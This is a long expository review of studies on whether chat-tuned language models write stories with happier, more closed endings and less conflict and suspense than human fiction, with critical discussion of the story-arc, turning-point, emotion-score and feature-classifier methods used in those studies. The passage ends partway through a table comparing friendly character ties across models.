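# Happy endings and missing conflict in stories written by chat-tuned language models

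## How chat models are trained and how a plot can be measured

A large language model is a program that takes some text and produces words likely to follow it. ChatGPT, Claude and similar assistants are language models that their developers have trained further to follow instructions and give answers people like. Users also ask them for stories. Since 2023 researchers have compared these stories with human fiction, and several groups report that the machine-written ones end more happily, resolve more of their plot threads and have less conflict and suspense.

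An invented example illustrates the complaint. A woman finds out that her brother forged their mother's signature to sell the family farm. In a typical chat-model ending, she drives out to confront him, he breaks down and admits to his debts, and they talk until dawn. The buyer agrees to lease them back the orchard, and in spring they plant a pear tree there. A human writer might instead end the story in court, where the judge asks the mother about the signature, and she looks at her son and says it is hers.

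Readers of many machine-written plots describe something like the first ending. For *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?*, Tian, Huang and colleagues (2024) interviewed annotators who had read stories by GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. One annotator disliked how often conflicts were "just resolved by 'talking it out'" or by some community effort.

### From base model to chat-tuned model

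Developers first train a base model on trillions of words of web pages, papers and code. It learns only to predict text, so when given the first half of a story, it continues in a similar style. Because it has not been trained as an assistant, it may respond to a request for a story by writing one or by writing more requests like it.

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned its base model GPT-3 into an assistant. The researchers hired 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to prompts. The model learned to imitate these answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Next, the contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer a contractor would prefer. Finally, they adjusted the first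 model by trial and error towards answers that the reward model scored highly. The steps from ranking onwards are called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A later method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs of answers instead of a reward model and makes the preferred answer in each pair more probable relative to the rejected one. RLHF and DPO are both forms of preference tuning.

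At this stage the model learns the preferences of a specific group of people, who Ouyang and colleagues say were mostly their own contractors and researchers. Users' requests also affect how much conflict a story has. One of the paper's sample prompts, invented but modelled on real usage, asks for a short story in which a bear goes to the beach, makes friends with a seal and returns home. It would be hard to add much conflict and still follow that instruction. A single sample prompt is weak evidence of what users want in general, but it shows that a gentle story may simply be what the user asked for.

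The newest stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Tulu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name. RLHF raises the average of r(x, y), the reward model's score for answer y to prompt x. RLVR keeps the same objective but replaces r(x, y) with v(x, y), the output of a program that checks whether a sum is right or whether the answer obeys a stated constraint. No program can check whether a story is good, so RLVR that uses only such checks should affect fiction only indirectly.

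In practice the stages are less clean than their names. The best-documented case is Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, for which Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, published the data and the intermediate versions (checkpoints) along with the finished models. Four details matter for anyone who wants to use these checkpoints to study stories:

- The base model is not innocent of chat. Its developers deliberately mixed instruction data into the last part of its text-prediction training.
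- SFT for the Instruct model, the one meant for ordinary chat, starts from the SFT version of a sibling model built for step-by-step reasoning. Some of the example answers come from GPT-4.1, which is itself chat-tuned, so its habits as a storyteller can pass down.
- The preference pairs do not record human choices. In some, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a very small one the rejected answer. In others a GPT model acted as judge, and the developers took the worst answer in the set as the rejected one.
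- About 50,000 of the 171,950 prompts in the last stage are general chat. There another language model grades the answer from 0 to 1, sometimes with no reference answer to compare it with.

So the "verifiable" stage of Olmo 3's training includes a good deal of judgement that can't be verified. It also includes role-play, which is a kind of fiction. Ettinger and colleagues took some of the chat prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found so much role-play in it that they capped each character at ten appearances. One character, Natsuki, appeared 1,284 times before the cap.

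Because chat models are trained in several stages, comparing a finished model with human writers cannot show where its happy endings come from. If GPT-4's stories do end more happily than human ones, the cause could be the text the base model was trained on, the example answers, the preferences, the final stage of training, or the wording of the request. Tian and colleagues could compare human plots only with those of the finished GPT-4, so they are right to offer RLHF as no more than "one possible explanation".

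In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) cut human stories off partway and had four successive versions of one Olmo model (base, SFT, DPO and RLVR) continue them. The four share their architecture, size and original training text, so a difference between two neighbouring versions can be attributed to the training stage between them, except between base and SFT, where the prompt changed too. The base model received only the raw opening of the story, whereas the other three were instructed to continue it "to its conclusion" in roughly a given number of words. If the SFT version wrapped things up more neatly than the base version, part of the reason could be that only the SFT version was asked for an ending. Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and report a separate control for it.

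### Four claims, not one

The complaint about chat-model fiction combines four claims. The first is that endings are happy, meaning that the main character finishes well off. The second is that endings are closed. Closure is the degree to which a story settles its questions and its characters' situations by the end, happily or not. The third is that stories have little conflict, meaning opposition between characters or between a character and circumstances. The fourth is that they have little suspense, meaning the reader's uncertainty about an outcome that matters.

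These can easily vary independently. The courtroom version of the farm story ends badly for the sister, but it is closed because the sale stands and everyone in the room knows whom the mother chose. *Romeo and Juliet* is also closed and full of conflict, yet the prologue announces the lovers' deaths, so the audience has little doubt about the ending. If the farm story keeps the pear tree but the brother confesses only on the last page, an hour before the sale goes through, it is happy, closed and tense almost to the end. If instead the sister forgives him and the two drive off with no farm and no plan, the ending is happy but wide open.

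Suspense depends on how a story is told as well as on what happens in it. Li and colleagues cite earlier narrative theory, from Sternberg (1978) and from Brewer and Lichtenstein (1982), in which suspense, curiosity and surprise arise from the order in which a teller reveals things. For example, a story about a forged signature changes depending on whether the reader learns of the forgery on page one or in the courtroom scene.

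Showing that GPT-4 favours happy endings therefore shows nothing about closure and little about suspense. Most studies measure one or two of the four, often with a proxy that only roughly matches the term.

### Story arcs

The most common tool for measuring a plot is the story arc, the rise and fall of the main character's fortune. The novelist Kurt Vonnegut proposed the idea in a master's thesis that his university rejected. He graphed the character's fortune from the beginning of a story to its end, and said in a lecture that the curves were simple enough to feed into a computer.

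Reagan, Mitchell and colleagues (2016), in *The emotional arcs of stories are dominated by six basic shapes*, applied his idea to 1,327 books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of free texts. They slid a 10,000-word window through each book and scored every window with a dictionary that rates how happy individual words are. Three statistical methods supported the same six curves. Tian and colleagues use seven, adding a double version of Man in a Hole.

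| Story arc | Course of the main character's fortune | Direction at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Rags to Riches | Low start, gradual rise | Up |
| Riches to Rags | High start, gradual fall | Down |
| Man in a Hole | High start, crisis, way out | Up |
| Double Man in a Hole | Two rounds of fall and rise | Up |
| Icarus | Rise, then a sharp fall | Down |
| Cinderella | Rise, fall, then a strong rise | Up |
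| Oedipus | Fall, rise, then a strong fall | Down |

Four of the seven arcs end on a rise and three on a fall, so counting how often a model writes each arc gives direct evidence about happy endings, but not about closure. GPT-4 hardly ever wrote Riches to Rags or Oedipus, which both end on a fall.

The two studies use the same names for story arcs but measure them differently. Reagan and colleagues measured the mood of the vocabulary, and they warn that this is not the plot. Their results support the warning, since one of the two books that best fit Rags to Riches is *Oscar Wilde, Art and Morality*, which is a defence of *The Picture of Dorian Gray*, not a story. Tian and colleagues had people read each plot and judge what happens to the protagonist, which is much closer to what Vonnegut meant. Even this method works only when it is clear whether the protagonist's fortune is rising or falling.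 Vonnegut tried to draw *Hamlet* and gave up because he could not say whether the ghost's message was good news or bad.

Human readers also download stories whose curves end in a fall. The most downloaded groups in the Gutenberg collection were Icarus and Oedipus, which both end that way, and two Man in a Hole arcs in a row, which end in a rise. A few very popular books weigh heavily in that result, and Reagan and colleagues call downloads a rough proxy for success.

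### Turning points, valence and arousal

A turning point is an event that changes the course of the plot. Tian and colleagues use five turning points from research on films by Papalampidi, Keller and Lapata (2019). The five, in their usual order, are the opportunity, which sets the story going; the change of plans, which defines or alters the main goal; the point of no return, after which the characters are committed; the major setback; and the climax. Annotators mark the sentence where each one falls, and the researchers divide its position by the length of the story, so 0.5 means halfway. If the setback and climax come early, the story has little room for things to go wrong.

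Turning points are a poor guide to closure because the scheme has no way to label an ending that resolves nothing. It defines the climax as the peak of the story, including the resolution of the central conflict, and annotators had to mark one in every story. They could leave out the second, third or fourth turning point if they were unsure, though the researchers discouraged this.

Turning points are also hard to locate. The annotators agreed well on their rough positions (a rank correlation of 0.90), but when Tian and colleagues tested human readers on finding the turning points in a plot, the readers were right only 46.6% of the time on average. The best of five language models, Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro, scored 31.3%. Those models date from 2024 and newer ones may well do better, but an automatic count of turning points still needs to be checked against human readers' judgments.

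The finest-grained measures are two emotion scores, valence and arousal. Valence is how positive or negative an expressed emotion is, and arousal is how intense it is, whether pleasant or not. Terror and elation both have high arousal, while boredom and contentment have low arousal. Tian and colleagues had GPT-4 name the main character and then, for every sentence, give three adjectives for what that character feels. They looked up the adjectives in a published lexicon that rates each word's valence and arousal from 0 to 1, averaged the three ratings for each score, and plotted the averages as a curve over the story.

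Using adjectives helps because the plots average about 700 words, too short for the 10,000-word windows that Reagan and colleagues used. They chose such long windows because word dictionaries, they warn, usually do worse than chance on single sentences. The drawback of using adjectives is that GPT-4 reads its own stories, and it might judge them more kindly or more harshly than a person would.

A more serious worry is that Tian and colleagues use arousal as a proxy for suspense. Their curve tracks what the character feels, not the suspense the reader feels. A scene where two people chat calmly over lunch, with a bomb under the table that only the reader knows about, would score very low. A heroine who sobs with joy through the last three pages would score high even if no question remained open. I expect arousal and suspense to go together in most stories, but a difference in arousal is only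 indirect evidence of a difference in suspense.

Measuring conflict poses a similar problem. Li and colleagues use the share of sentences that an automatic classifier labels with a conflict emotion, so their measure would miss most of the conflict in a story about siblings who ruin one another while staying polite.

### Which human stories?

These scores can be interpreted only against a human baseline, a set of human stories that researchers compare with the model's. Tian and colleagues used 819 Wikipedia plot summaries of recent English-language films, leaving out the best-known films so that GPT-4 would be less likely to have seen them in training. They then had GPT-4 write a summary from the same title, genre and opening situation. This is a good comparison because both texts are summaries with the same starting point. But a summary records what happens and omits most of how a film builds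 suspense, so this method is much better for testing the claim about happy endings than the claim about suspense.

Li and colleagues used three human baselines: 3,023 stories published in *The New Yorker* between 1945 and 2019; 230 stories that recruited writers produced from prompts in guided workshops; and 100 stories from StoryStar, a website where anyone can post. The human sets themselves differ, with sentences of conflict, surprise or curiosity making up about 41% of the magazine fiction and 23% of the StoryStar fiction. A model that writes one fixed kind of story will therefore look more or less deficient depending on which human stories it is compared with. Li and colleagues write that their model would seem a catastrophe if judged against *The New Yorker* alone, but largely faithful to human writing if judged against StoryStar alone.

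## Plots judged by human readers

Tian and colleagues presented their comparison of film plots with GPT-4's versions in November 2024 at EMNLP, a conference on language processing. They describe it as the first quantitative framework for benchmarking how narratives develop. They tested GPT-4-0613, which dates from June 2023, so the results are not evidence about current models. The results are still useful because people read the plots and judged how things turned out for the main character.

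Sixteen annotators read 440 of the 1,638 film synopses and GPT-4 counterparts. Each had a degree in English, was working towards one, or had analysed stories before, and all completed training sessions and a qualification task. Three annotators read each text, chose one of the seven story arcs for it and marked its turning points. A typical text was about 38 sentences long.

The readers' agreement on arcs, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.62, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Given how often each arc came up, this means two readers chose the same arc roughly seven times in ten. Some of the disagreements would not affect the question of happy endings. For example, if one reader calls a plot Man in a Hole and another calls it Cinderella, both think it ends on a rise.

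### Where the plots end

| Story arc | Human films | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Man in a Hole | 30.7% | 51.3% |
| Double Man in a Hole | 21.0% | 12.6% |
| Cinderella | 15.1% | 17.2% |
| Rags to Riches | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| **All arcs that end on a rise** | **71.2%** | **94.1%** |
| Riches to Rags | 14.6% | 1.3% |
| Oedipus | 9.3% | 1.7% |
| Icarus | 4.9% | 2.9% |
| **All arcs that end on a fall** | **28.8%** | **5.9%** |

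The best evidence in the study comes from adding up the shares that Tian and colleagues report. More than a quarter of the films end on a fall, compared with about one in 17 of GPT-4's plots. The percentages are consistent with 205 human plots and 238 by GPT-4, which is close to the reported total of 440. On those counts, 59 films and 14 GPT-4 plots end on a fall. The gap is 23 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7 points either way, so chance is very unlikely to explain it.

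The figures for single arcs are much less reliable. GPT-4's 1.3% for Riches to Rags (a steady decline) would be three plots, and its 1.7% for Oedipus (a recovery that fails) would be four. For Icarus, the counts would be ten films and seven GPT-4 plots, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4's shortage of unhappy endings is therefore mostly a shortage of Riches to Rags and Oedipus plots.

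Human films also tend to end well, but the tendency is stronger in GPT-4's stories. Man in a Hole is the most common arc in both.

The same table gives much less support to the claim that GPT-4's stories have little conflict. Rags to Riches is the only arc without a fall, so 87% of GPT-4's plots contain at least one, compared with 96% of the films. Counting both falls in Double Man in a Hole and Oedipus, the average film has about 1.3 falls and the average GPT-4 plot about 1.0. This difference is modest, and a bigger one is in whether the character recovers. Of the plots that contain a fall, 30% of the human ones end on one, compared with only 7% of GPT-4's.

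A fall in fortune is also not quite the same as conflict, since a character can lose everything to an illness without anyone opposing her. The scheme has no arc for a mixed ending either. The seven shares add up to 100%, so a story whose heroine wins her case but loses her brother had to be counted as either a rise or a fall.

### The setback and the climax come early

GPT-4 placed the first three turning points (the opportunity, the change of plans and the point of no return) about where the films have them. It placed the major setback and the climax noticeably earlier than the films do. Tian and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 can set up a story but struggles to develop its most important moments.

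If the brother in the farm story breaks down and confesses at sentence 25 of 38 instead of sentence 33, thirteen sentences of lease negotiations and tree planting follow after the main question is settled. An early climax leaves room for a long, comfortable aftermath, which fits the complaint that these stories tie everything up.

Tian and colleagues believe that GPT-4 gives less space to the setback and the climax, and they say they noticed "anecdotally" that both pass quickly. But the positions of these events alone can't show how much space they get. If the climax stayed where it was, a setback that came earlier could also last longer. The distance between the two would be a better measure of how long the character stays in trouble.

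The paper also uses emotion scores as evidence. Averaged over many plots, valence is higher in GPT-4's stories and arousal is lower. Both gaps grow from the midpoint to the end. The differences are not huge in absolute terms, since the arousal chart covers only 0.50 to 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The valence curve mostly repeats the result about arcs. If 94% of one group of plots end on a rise, their average mood near the end will be higher. The agreement is still useful because human annotators chose the arcs, while GPT-4 chose the adjectives behind the emotion scores. This makes it less likely that the higher scores come only from GPT-4 overrating the mood of its own stories.

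The arousal curve is the main evidence for the claim about suspense, but it is harder to interpret. A writer who leaves most main characters contented will produce low arousal at the end, however nervous the reader was two paragraphs earlier. The happy endings could therefore explain the widening gap. Comparing only plots with the same arc, such as human and GPT-4 versions of Man in a Hole, would help test this. If the human ones still had higher arousal, the case for weaker suspense would be stronger.

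### Summarising a film and inventing one

Tian and colleagues changed the names and other identifying details in the titles and openings they gave GPT-4, which made it harder for the model to recall the real film.

My main worry is that the comparison sets Wikipedia summaries of finished films, each about 700 words long, against plots that GPT-4 invented at that length. A person asked to invent a plot at summary length might also rush to the crisis and then fill the remaining space with consequences. A fair test would give human writers the same titles, genres and openings and ask them to invent 700-word synopses.

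This problem is more serious for the turning points than for the arcs. A word limit could plausibly disturb a writer's pacing, but it is much less likely to turn a sad ending into a happy one, since a sad ending doesn't need more words.

The choice of films matters too: 28.8% is the rate of unhappy endings in these films, not in human fiction generally.

Tian and colleagues tested whether models write poor plots because they understand plots poorly, but not whether RLHF causes the happy endings. When asked to find the turning points in a synopsis, GPT-4 correctly identified the major setback 23.3% of the time and the climax 25.4% of the time, about half as often as human readers. These are also the two events that GPT-4 places too early in its own plots, which at first seems to support this explanation.

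Poor understanding of plot does not explain the results for the other turning points. GPT-4 was even worse at identifying the change of plans (20.1%) and the point of no return (13.8%), yet it put both in about the right place when it wrote. Poor understanding also does not explain why the errors go in one direction, since a writer who didn't understand plots should sometimes produce tragedies by accident as well as triumphs. Adding arcs or turning points to the prompt made GPT-4's plots more varied and more suspenseful, so it could do better than its default. That makes a simple lack of ability less likely, but it does not show that RLHF is the cause.

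### Trouble that a festival can fix

One of Tian and colleagues' annotators complained that GPT-4's conflicts are resolved by talking or by a community effort. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (Rettberg and Wigers, 2025) describes almost the same solution in stories by a later OpenAI model, gpt-4o-mini. In January 2025, Rettberg and Wigers generated 11,800 stories, 50 for each of 236 countries and territories. The prompt asked for a 1,500-word "potential" story of a given nationality, such as Norwegian or Angolan. They included the word "potential" because without it, the model often summarised existing novels in early tests.

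In the typical American story, a woman comes back to her small home town after stressful years in the city. The town has a problem, perhaps that people are leaving or that a developer wants to knock down the old buildings. She organises a community event, the town recovers its spirit, and she decides to stay. In the Norwegian version, a girl meets a spirit in the forest who warns her that people and nature have fallen out of balance. In most of these stories, she too gets the villagers together. In a story for Ghana, the young people have forgotten the old traditions, so the protagonist holds a festival and teaches everybody the dances.

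These plots contain conflict in a minimal sense, since a developer who wants to flatten the town is an opponent. But the remedy doesn't fit the problem. A festival would not obviously stop a demolition, but in these stories it seems to work nearly every time. The mismatch is worse when the problem is a war. In one Palestinian story, soldiers force the villagers into a refugee camp. A journalist takes an interest, the community paints murals, protests spread abroad, and eventually a peace agreement lets everyone go home.

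Some stories don't fit the pattern. In another Palestinian story, soldiers attack a group of young men near an olive grove, and the soldiers later return with raised rifles during a festival. Rettberg and Wigers note that the story has no real ending, as it closes with a statement that the struggle will go on. So gpt-4o-mini could produce open conflict and leave it unresolved without being told to. Some of the Indian stories are about leaving the village for an education, although in many of those the protagonist comes back.

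A story can also have a lot of conflict but very little suspense. *Experimental narratives* (Beguš, 2023) includes a GPT-4 story about Dr. Elara Morgan, who falls in love with Aria, the humanoid she has built. A man named Grayson wants the technology and threatens to expose the relationship. The couple investigate his organisation and find that it plans to build an army of obedient humanoids. They defeat the organisation, Morgan becomes a hero, and the closing line is that love knows no boundaries.

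Beguš, a literary scholar at the University of California, Berkeley, uses this story to illustrate the lack of tension in GPT-4's writing. The plot includes blackmail, pursuit and countless lives at risk, so a measure that counted opponents or threats would give it a high score for conflict. But the story covers all the agents and riddles that the couple face on the way in a single sentence, and the narrator explains each motive as soon as it comes up, so the reader never has time to wonder.

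Her study includes matched human stories, which Rettberg and Wigers lack. In June 2019 she had 250 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, continue a story in which someone falls in love with an artificial human. She used two openings, one in which the lover made the artificial human and one in which somebody else did. In March 2023 she gave the same openings to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and collected 40 stories from each model. Because the 2019 writers had no access to chatbots, she could be confident that people wrote those stories.

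According to Beguš, most of the GPT stories treat the romance as a sign of social progress, and failed love affairs are rare. The stories usually end with a moral. The crowdworkers' stories are stranger. In one, a man named Robert lives quietly with his android Sarah for seven years and then dies in his sleep. She calls the fire department, erases her memories of him and shuts down. His son's family inherits her, renames her Judith and makes her the nanny.

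Crowdworkers also wrote happy endings. In one of their stories, a scientist named Louis sells his robot to a lonely man for 50 million dollars, has the man killed a week later, takes the robot back and moves with her to Bermuda, where they live happily ever after. The author adds a moral, which is not to trust the evil creator. The ending is as happy for Louis and as closed as any by GPT-4. It would count as a rise on a story arc if Louis is the protagonist, but it feels different from GPT-4's endings because he gets away with murder.

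Beguš's statistical tests concern the gender of the characters, and she did not count endings. Her judgements about the plots of the GPT stories are those of one reader, expressed in words like "overwhelmingly". She also slightly overstates some of the contrasts. For example, she lists society's disapproval among the themes that only the human writers took up, but her own outline of a GPT-4 story includes a paragraph about social pressure. The GPT stories were not fully independent, because she generated half of them in a shared window, and one picked up the plot of the story before it.

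She repeated the experiment in May 2024 with 50 stories from Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, and found them almost indistinguishable from GPT-4's, including in their optimism about technology. Yet the two stories she sets side by side end differently. GPT-4's ends with a love that endures and changes society, while the last line of Llama 3's leaves the fate of all three characters unresolved. The stories have nearly the same characters and the same plot up to that point, so a comparison of their general structure could easily miss the difference in their endings.

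### What a study can show without matching human stories

Rettberg and Wigers have far more stories than Beguš but no human-written ones for the same prompt. Rettberg closely read all 200 American, Norwegian, Palestinian and Israeli stories and sampled stories from many other countries. She and Wigers found that the same material kept recurring after about ten stories from a country. They used word counts and other automatic tools to get an overview of the rest. Their article was still awaiting peer review when it appeared in July 2025.

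Some of the findings need no comparison with human writers. Of the 50 Norwegian stories, 20 are titled "The Whispering Pines", and 23 of the 50 American ones have titles that begin with "The Last Train". Among 50 Norwegian writers, 20 would not choose the same title, so repetition this extreme comes from the model and its prompt. A large sample from one model is the right way to find it.

The Palestinian stories have soldiers and the Norwegian ones have forest spirits, although only the nationality in the prompt differed. So the model adjusts the amount and kind of conflict to the request. The Israeli stories, however, replace organised enemies with vaguely described individuals or a property developer.

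Without a comparison to human-written stories, it is harder to tell whether these stories have less conflict than human ones. A person asked for a "potential Norwegian story" might also write about fjords, grandmothers and tradition, because the wording suggests a story about heritage. Rettberg and Wigers themselves leave open whether their prompt caused the similarity. They also generated 50 stories with no nationality in the prompt, and the whole collection is public, so anyone can check whether those stories also feature festivals and homecomings.

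The paper compares the stories informally with human genres, and the result depends heavily on the genre chosen. The American plot closely resembles a Hallmark film, a type of American television romance, but without the love story. The paper cites a *New York Times* analysis of 424 Hallmark films, in which 40% had the protagonist return to the small town where she grew up. Compared with those films, the model's plots look fairly ordinary.

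The Norwegian stories look odd beside Norwegian folktales because their protagonists return home. In the best-known folktales, a boy called Askeladden leaves an oppressive family, outwits his opponents and wins the princess and half the kingdom. He never goes home, yet his ending is at least as happy as that of the girl who saves her village, and just as closed. Rettberg and Wigers' description, stability over change, is therefore more accurate than a general complaint about happy endings.

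They suspect that filtered training data and later safety training both contribute to the blandness. Their account of the safety training draws on OpenAI's description of its o-series reasoning models, and they wrongly include gpt-4o-mini in that series.

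## Automated comparisons of thousands of stories

*StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) compared 61,608 stories, using language models to read them because sixteen annotators can read a few hundred short plots but not tens of thousands of full stories. The stories average about 4,750 words, long enough to include subplots and flashbacks that don't fit in a 700-word synopsis. The models that wrote stories for the study are also much newer than GPT-4: Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5.

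The human side consists of 10,272 short stories from published anthologies. The procedure went as follows:

1. Gemini 2.5 Flash read each human story and wrote a premise for it of up to 120 words, with a target length attached.
2. Each of the five models wrote a story from every premise, apart from 24 refusals.
3. For 100 of the premises, GPT-5.1 turned all six versions of the story into outlines under ten headings, such as events, setting and revelation.
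4. GPT-5.1 compared the outlines and proposed questions on which the versions differed, for example whether the protagonist's choice or an outside event brings about the resolution. After merging near-duplicates, the researchers had 304 questions, which they call features.
5. Gemini 3 Flash read every story in full and answered the questions.
6. The researchers trained a classifier to tell human stories from AI ones by these answers, then tested it on premises it had not seen.

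They left out 47 features that depend on style, such as sentence rhythm, and the classifier reached a macro-F1 of 93.2% with the remaining 257. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the human and AI classes. Each F1 score is 2PR/(P + R), where P is the share of stories labeled as that class that belong to it, and R is the share of stories in that class that are labeled correctly. Five in six of the stories are AI-written, so labeling every story "AI" would be right 83.3% of the time but would give a macro-F1 of only about 45%.

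The 93.2% result is impressive but not mainly about endings. The features also cover details such as whether a story dwells on smell, which 82% of AI stories and 57% of human ones do. A classifier that used only the plot features reached 74.5%, and one that used everything except the plot features lost just 0.4 points. For happy endings and missing conflict, the relevant evidence is how often particular answers came up.

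### How the stories resolve

Russell and colleagues identify 30 core features that distinguish human stories from AI stories in a similar way for all five models. Several concern the ending, the conflict or the order in which the reader learns things.

| Feature | Human | AI (average of five models) |
|---|---|---|
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 27% | 47% |
| The protagonist's choice drives the resolution | 46% | 69% |
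| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| The protagonist's choices are morally mixed | 59% | 38% |
| Unbroken chain of causes from first incident to ending (1–5) | 3.92 | 4.20 |
| A revelation changes the meaning of earlier scenes (1–5) | 3.28 | 2.95 |
| Time jumps delay revelations (1–5) | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| The story builds up its characters before serious danger (1–5) | 2.76 | 2.99 |

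In a typical AI ending, the main character makes a decision, and the story often resolves when she comes to see her situation differently. The courtroom version of the farm story would have neither feature, because the mother's reply to the judge decides the outcome and the sister can only watch.

Neither answer shows whether an ending is happy. A widow who accepts her husband's death resolves her story through inner acceptance, and so does a man who forgives his brother over lunch. None of the core features measures how well the main character ends up. The outlines recorded how each major character's emotions change from beginning to end, so GPT-5.1 had the information to propose such a feature. Its absence from the core features is weak evidence that these models differ less from human writers in how happy their endings are than in, say, moralising. The evidence is weak because a core feature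 had to pass several statistical tests, including one for agreement among the five models, and a strong tendency toward happy endings in only three of them could have failed that test.

Russell and colleagues also report that 42% of human stories have subplots that echo the main theme, against 21% of model stories. Adding the stories with no subplots, 57% and 79%, brings the totals to 99% and 100%, so nearly every subplot in either group echoes the theme. The second comparison therefore only restates the finding that human writers use subplots more often. These figures give no reason to think that their subplots are looser.

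The last three rows of the table have more to do with surprise and curiosity than with suspense. Human stories contain more revelations that force a reader to rethink what came before. The AI stories score a little higher for making the reader care about the characters before danger arrives, which should, if anything, increase suspense. These differences are all about a third of a point or less on a five-point scale.

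Russell and colleagues write that human authors are more comfortable with ambiguous endings, but they do not report what share of the stories in either group end unresolved. *CASPER in the Machine*, a study of protagonists by Brei, Sharma and colleagues presented at the ACL conference on language processing in July 2026, measures closure directly.

Brei and colleagues took eight pairs of opposites for describing a protagonist from the literary scholar Baruch Hochman: stylised or natural, coherent or incoherent, whole or fragmentary, literal or symbolic, complex or simple, transparent or opaque, changing or static, and closed or open. A character is closed if the story clearly resolves their arc and settles all questions about them. In the Harry Potter books, Fred Weasley is closed because he dies and no major questions about him remain, while Draco Malfoy is open because his morals and future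 remain unclear.

Brei and colleagues collected 200 human stories from a Reddit forum for short fiction, and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B wrote a matching prompt for each. GPT-4o-mini and seven open models from the Llama, Phi and Mistral families then wrote 4,400 stories. Llama 3.3 70B also labeled the protagonists using eight pairs of labels. For seven of the pairs, most protagonists in the human stories and most in the generated stories had the same label. The exception was closure, where more than half of the generated protagonists were labeled closed, compared with fewer than half of those in the human stories. Even in science fiction and fantasy, which Brei and colleagues single out for its unanswered questions, 59% of the generated protagonists were labeled closed.

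However, the classifier makes many mistakes on this label. Brei and colleagues tested it on 100 stories labelled by trained annotators, half of them written by humans and half by GPT-4o-mini. The annotators judged 41% of the protagonists closed, but the classifier called only 25% closed. Given the reported error rate of 22%, it must have missed 19 of the 41 closed protagonists and wrongly called 3 of the 59 open ones closed. At that miss rate, it would find closure in only about 54% of stories even if every protagonist were closed, yet it found closure in 59% of the science fiction and fantasy stories. Either 100 stories are too few to estimate the error rate reliably, or the classifier behaves differently on different sets of stories. In the second case, some of the gap between human and generated stories could come from the classifier.

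Another problem is that Brei and colleagues asked the models for "a complete short story", while the Reddit writers could post whatever they liked. A model could reasonably take "complete" as a request for closure. The gap in closure is probably real, since the annotators' labels show that the classifier tends to miss closure rather than find it where there is none. But the size of the gap is uncertain, and so is the claim that most protagonists in the human-written stories stay open.

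Larger models did not close the gap. Those with at least 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training) had nearly the same closure rate as smaller ones. The main difference was that smaller models wrote about 10% more stylised characters. The largest model known to be in this comparison has 70 billion parameters, and no model in it is newer than January 2025, so the result does not extend to GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

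Closure also varied widely between attempts at the same prompt. The open models wrote three stories from every prompt, and the closure label stayed the same across all the runs for only 3% of prompts, the lowest figure of the eight pairs. Part of that variation must be labelling error, but a model that leans towards closed endings evidently also writes open ones from the same prompt.

### Bleak settings and tidy endings

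A chat model's stories can be neat without being cheerful, although critics usually treat the two traits as one fault. Of the five models that Russell and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash wrote the tidiest endings and long aftermaths, but it also had the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories labelled bleak and oppressive. Its stories were also more likely to follow the pattern of a siege or an ordeal. All five models worked from the same premises, so the subject matter cannot explain why Gemini's settings were bleaker.

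A reader who opened one of these stories in the middle would be unlikely to call it cheerful, although a bleak setting can still lead to a happy ending. A story about a siege, for example, could end with the survivors walking out into the sunshine.

The intensity of events rises less in Claude Sonnet 4.6's stories than in those of any other source, including human writers. Claude also favours epilogues and quiet endings, and 62% of its stories honour and continue literary tradition instead of challenging it, compared with 39–56% for the other sources. The flat escalation is the closest *StoryScope* comes to evidence of weak suspense, since readers have less to fear when trouble doesn't get worse. But it is specific to Claude, so it can't support a claim about chat models in general. A story can also be suspenseful without escalating, as when a family waits all night for a phone call.

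GPT-5.4 fits the stereotype least well. It tends to leave reconciliations partial or ambiguous, whereas the annotators of GPT-4's plots complained about conflicts that ended when everyone talked them out. It overturns the reader's expectations in 41% of its stories, compared with 27–36% for the other four models. Gossip and rumour drive the plot in 64% of its stories, more than in any other source, and gossip usually sets people against each other. The studies of GPT-4 and GPT-5.4 used different premises, lengths and measures, so they cannot show whether OpenAI's models have improved.

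DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 have fewer distinctive habits. DeepSeek reveals crucial background earlier than other writers do, which could make readers less curious. Kimi is close to the average of the AI models.

These differences fit the shorter core list, which contains features for clear themes, single-track plots and acceptance, but none for joy. All five models tend to explain what a story means and have the protagonist resolve the plot. The models differ in how dark their stories are, how far the plots escalate and whether the characters really reconcile.

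### Friendly and hostile ties

*StoryScope* gives little direct evidence on how much conflict a story contains. Fewer subplots leave less room for opposition, and a morally clear protagonist has less inner conflict, but a story with one plot and such a protagonist can still have a terrifying enemy. Nonaka and Perry (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures*, came closer to measuring conflict by looking at whether characters meet in pleasant or unpleasant circumstances.

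One study compared 168 human science fiction stories from Project Gutenberg with about 250 each from GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash. A program cut each story into about a hundred short passages, and a sentiment classifier scored every passage as positive or negative. Two characters named in the same passage have a tie, which counts as friendly (+1) if the passages they share are positive on average and as −1 if they are negative. The average over all ties in a story, s, runs from −1 to +1, so the share of friendly ties is (1 + s)/2.

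| Writer | Average tie | Share of friendly ties |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | −0.061 | 47% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.235 | 62% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.312 | 66% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.374 | 69% |
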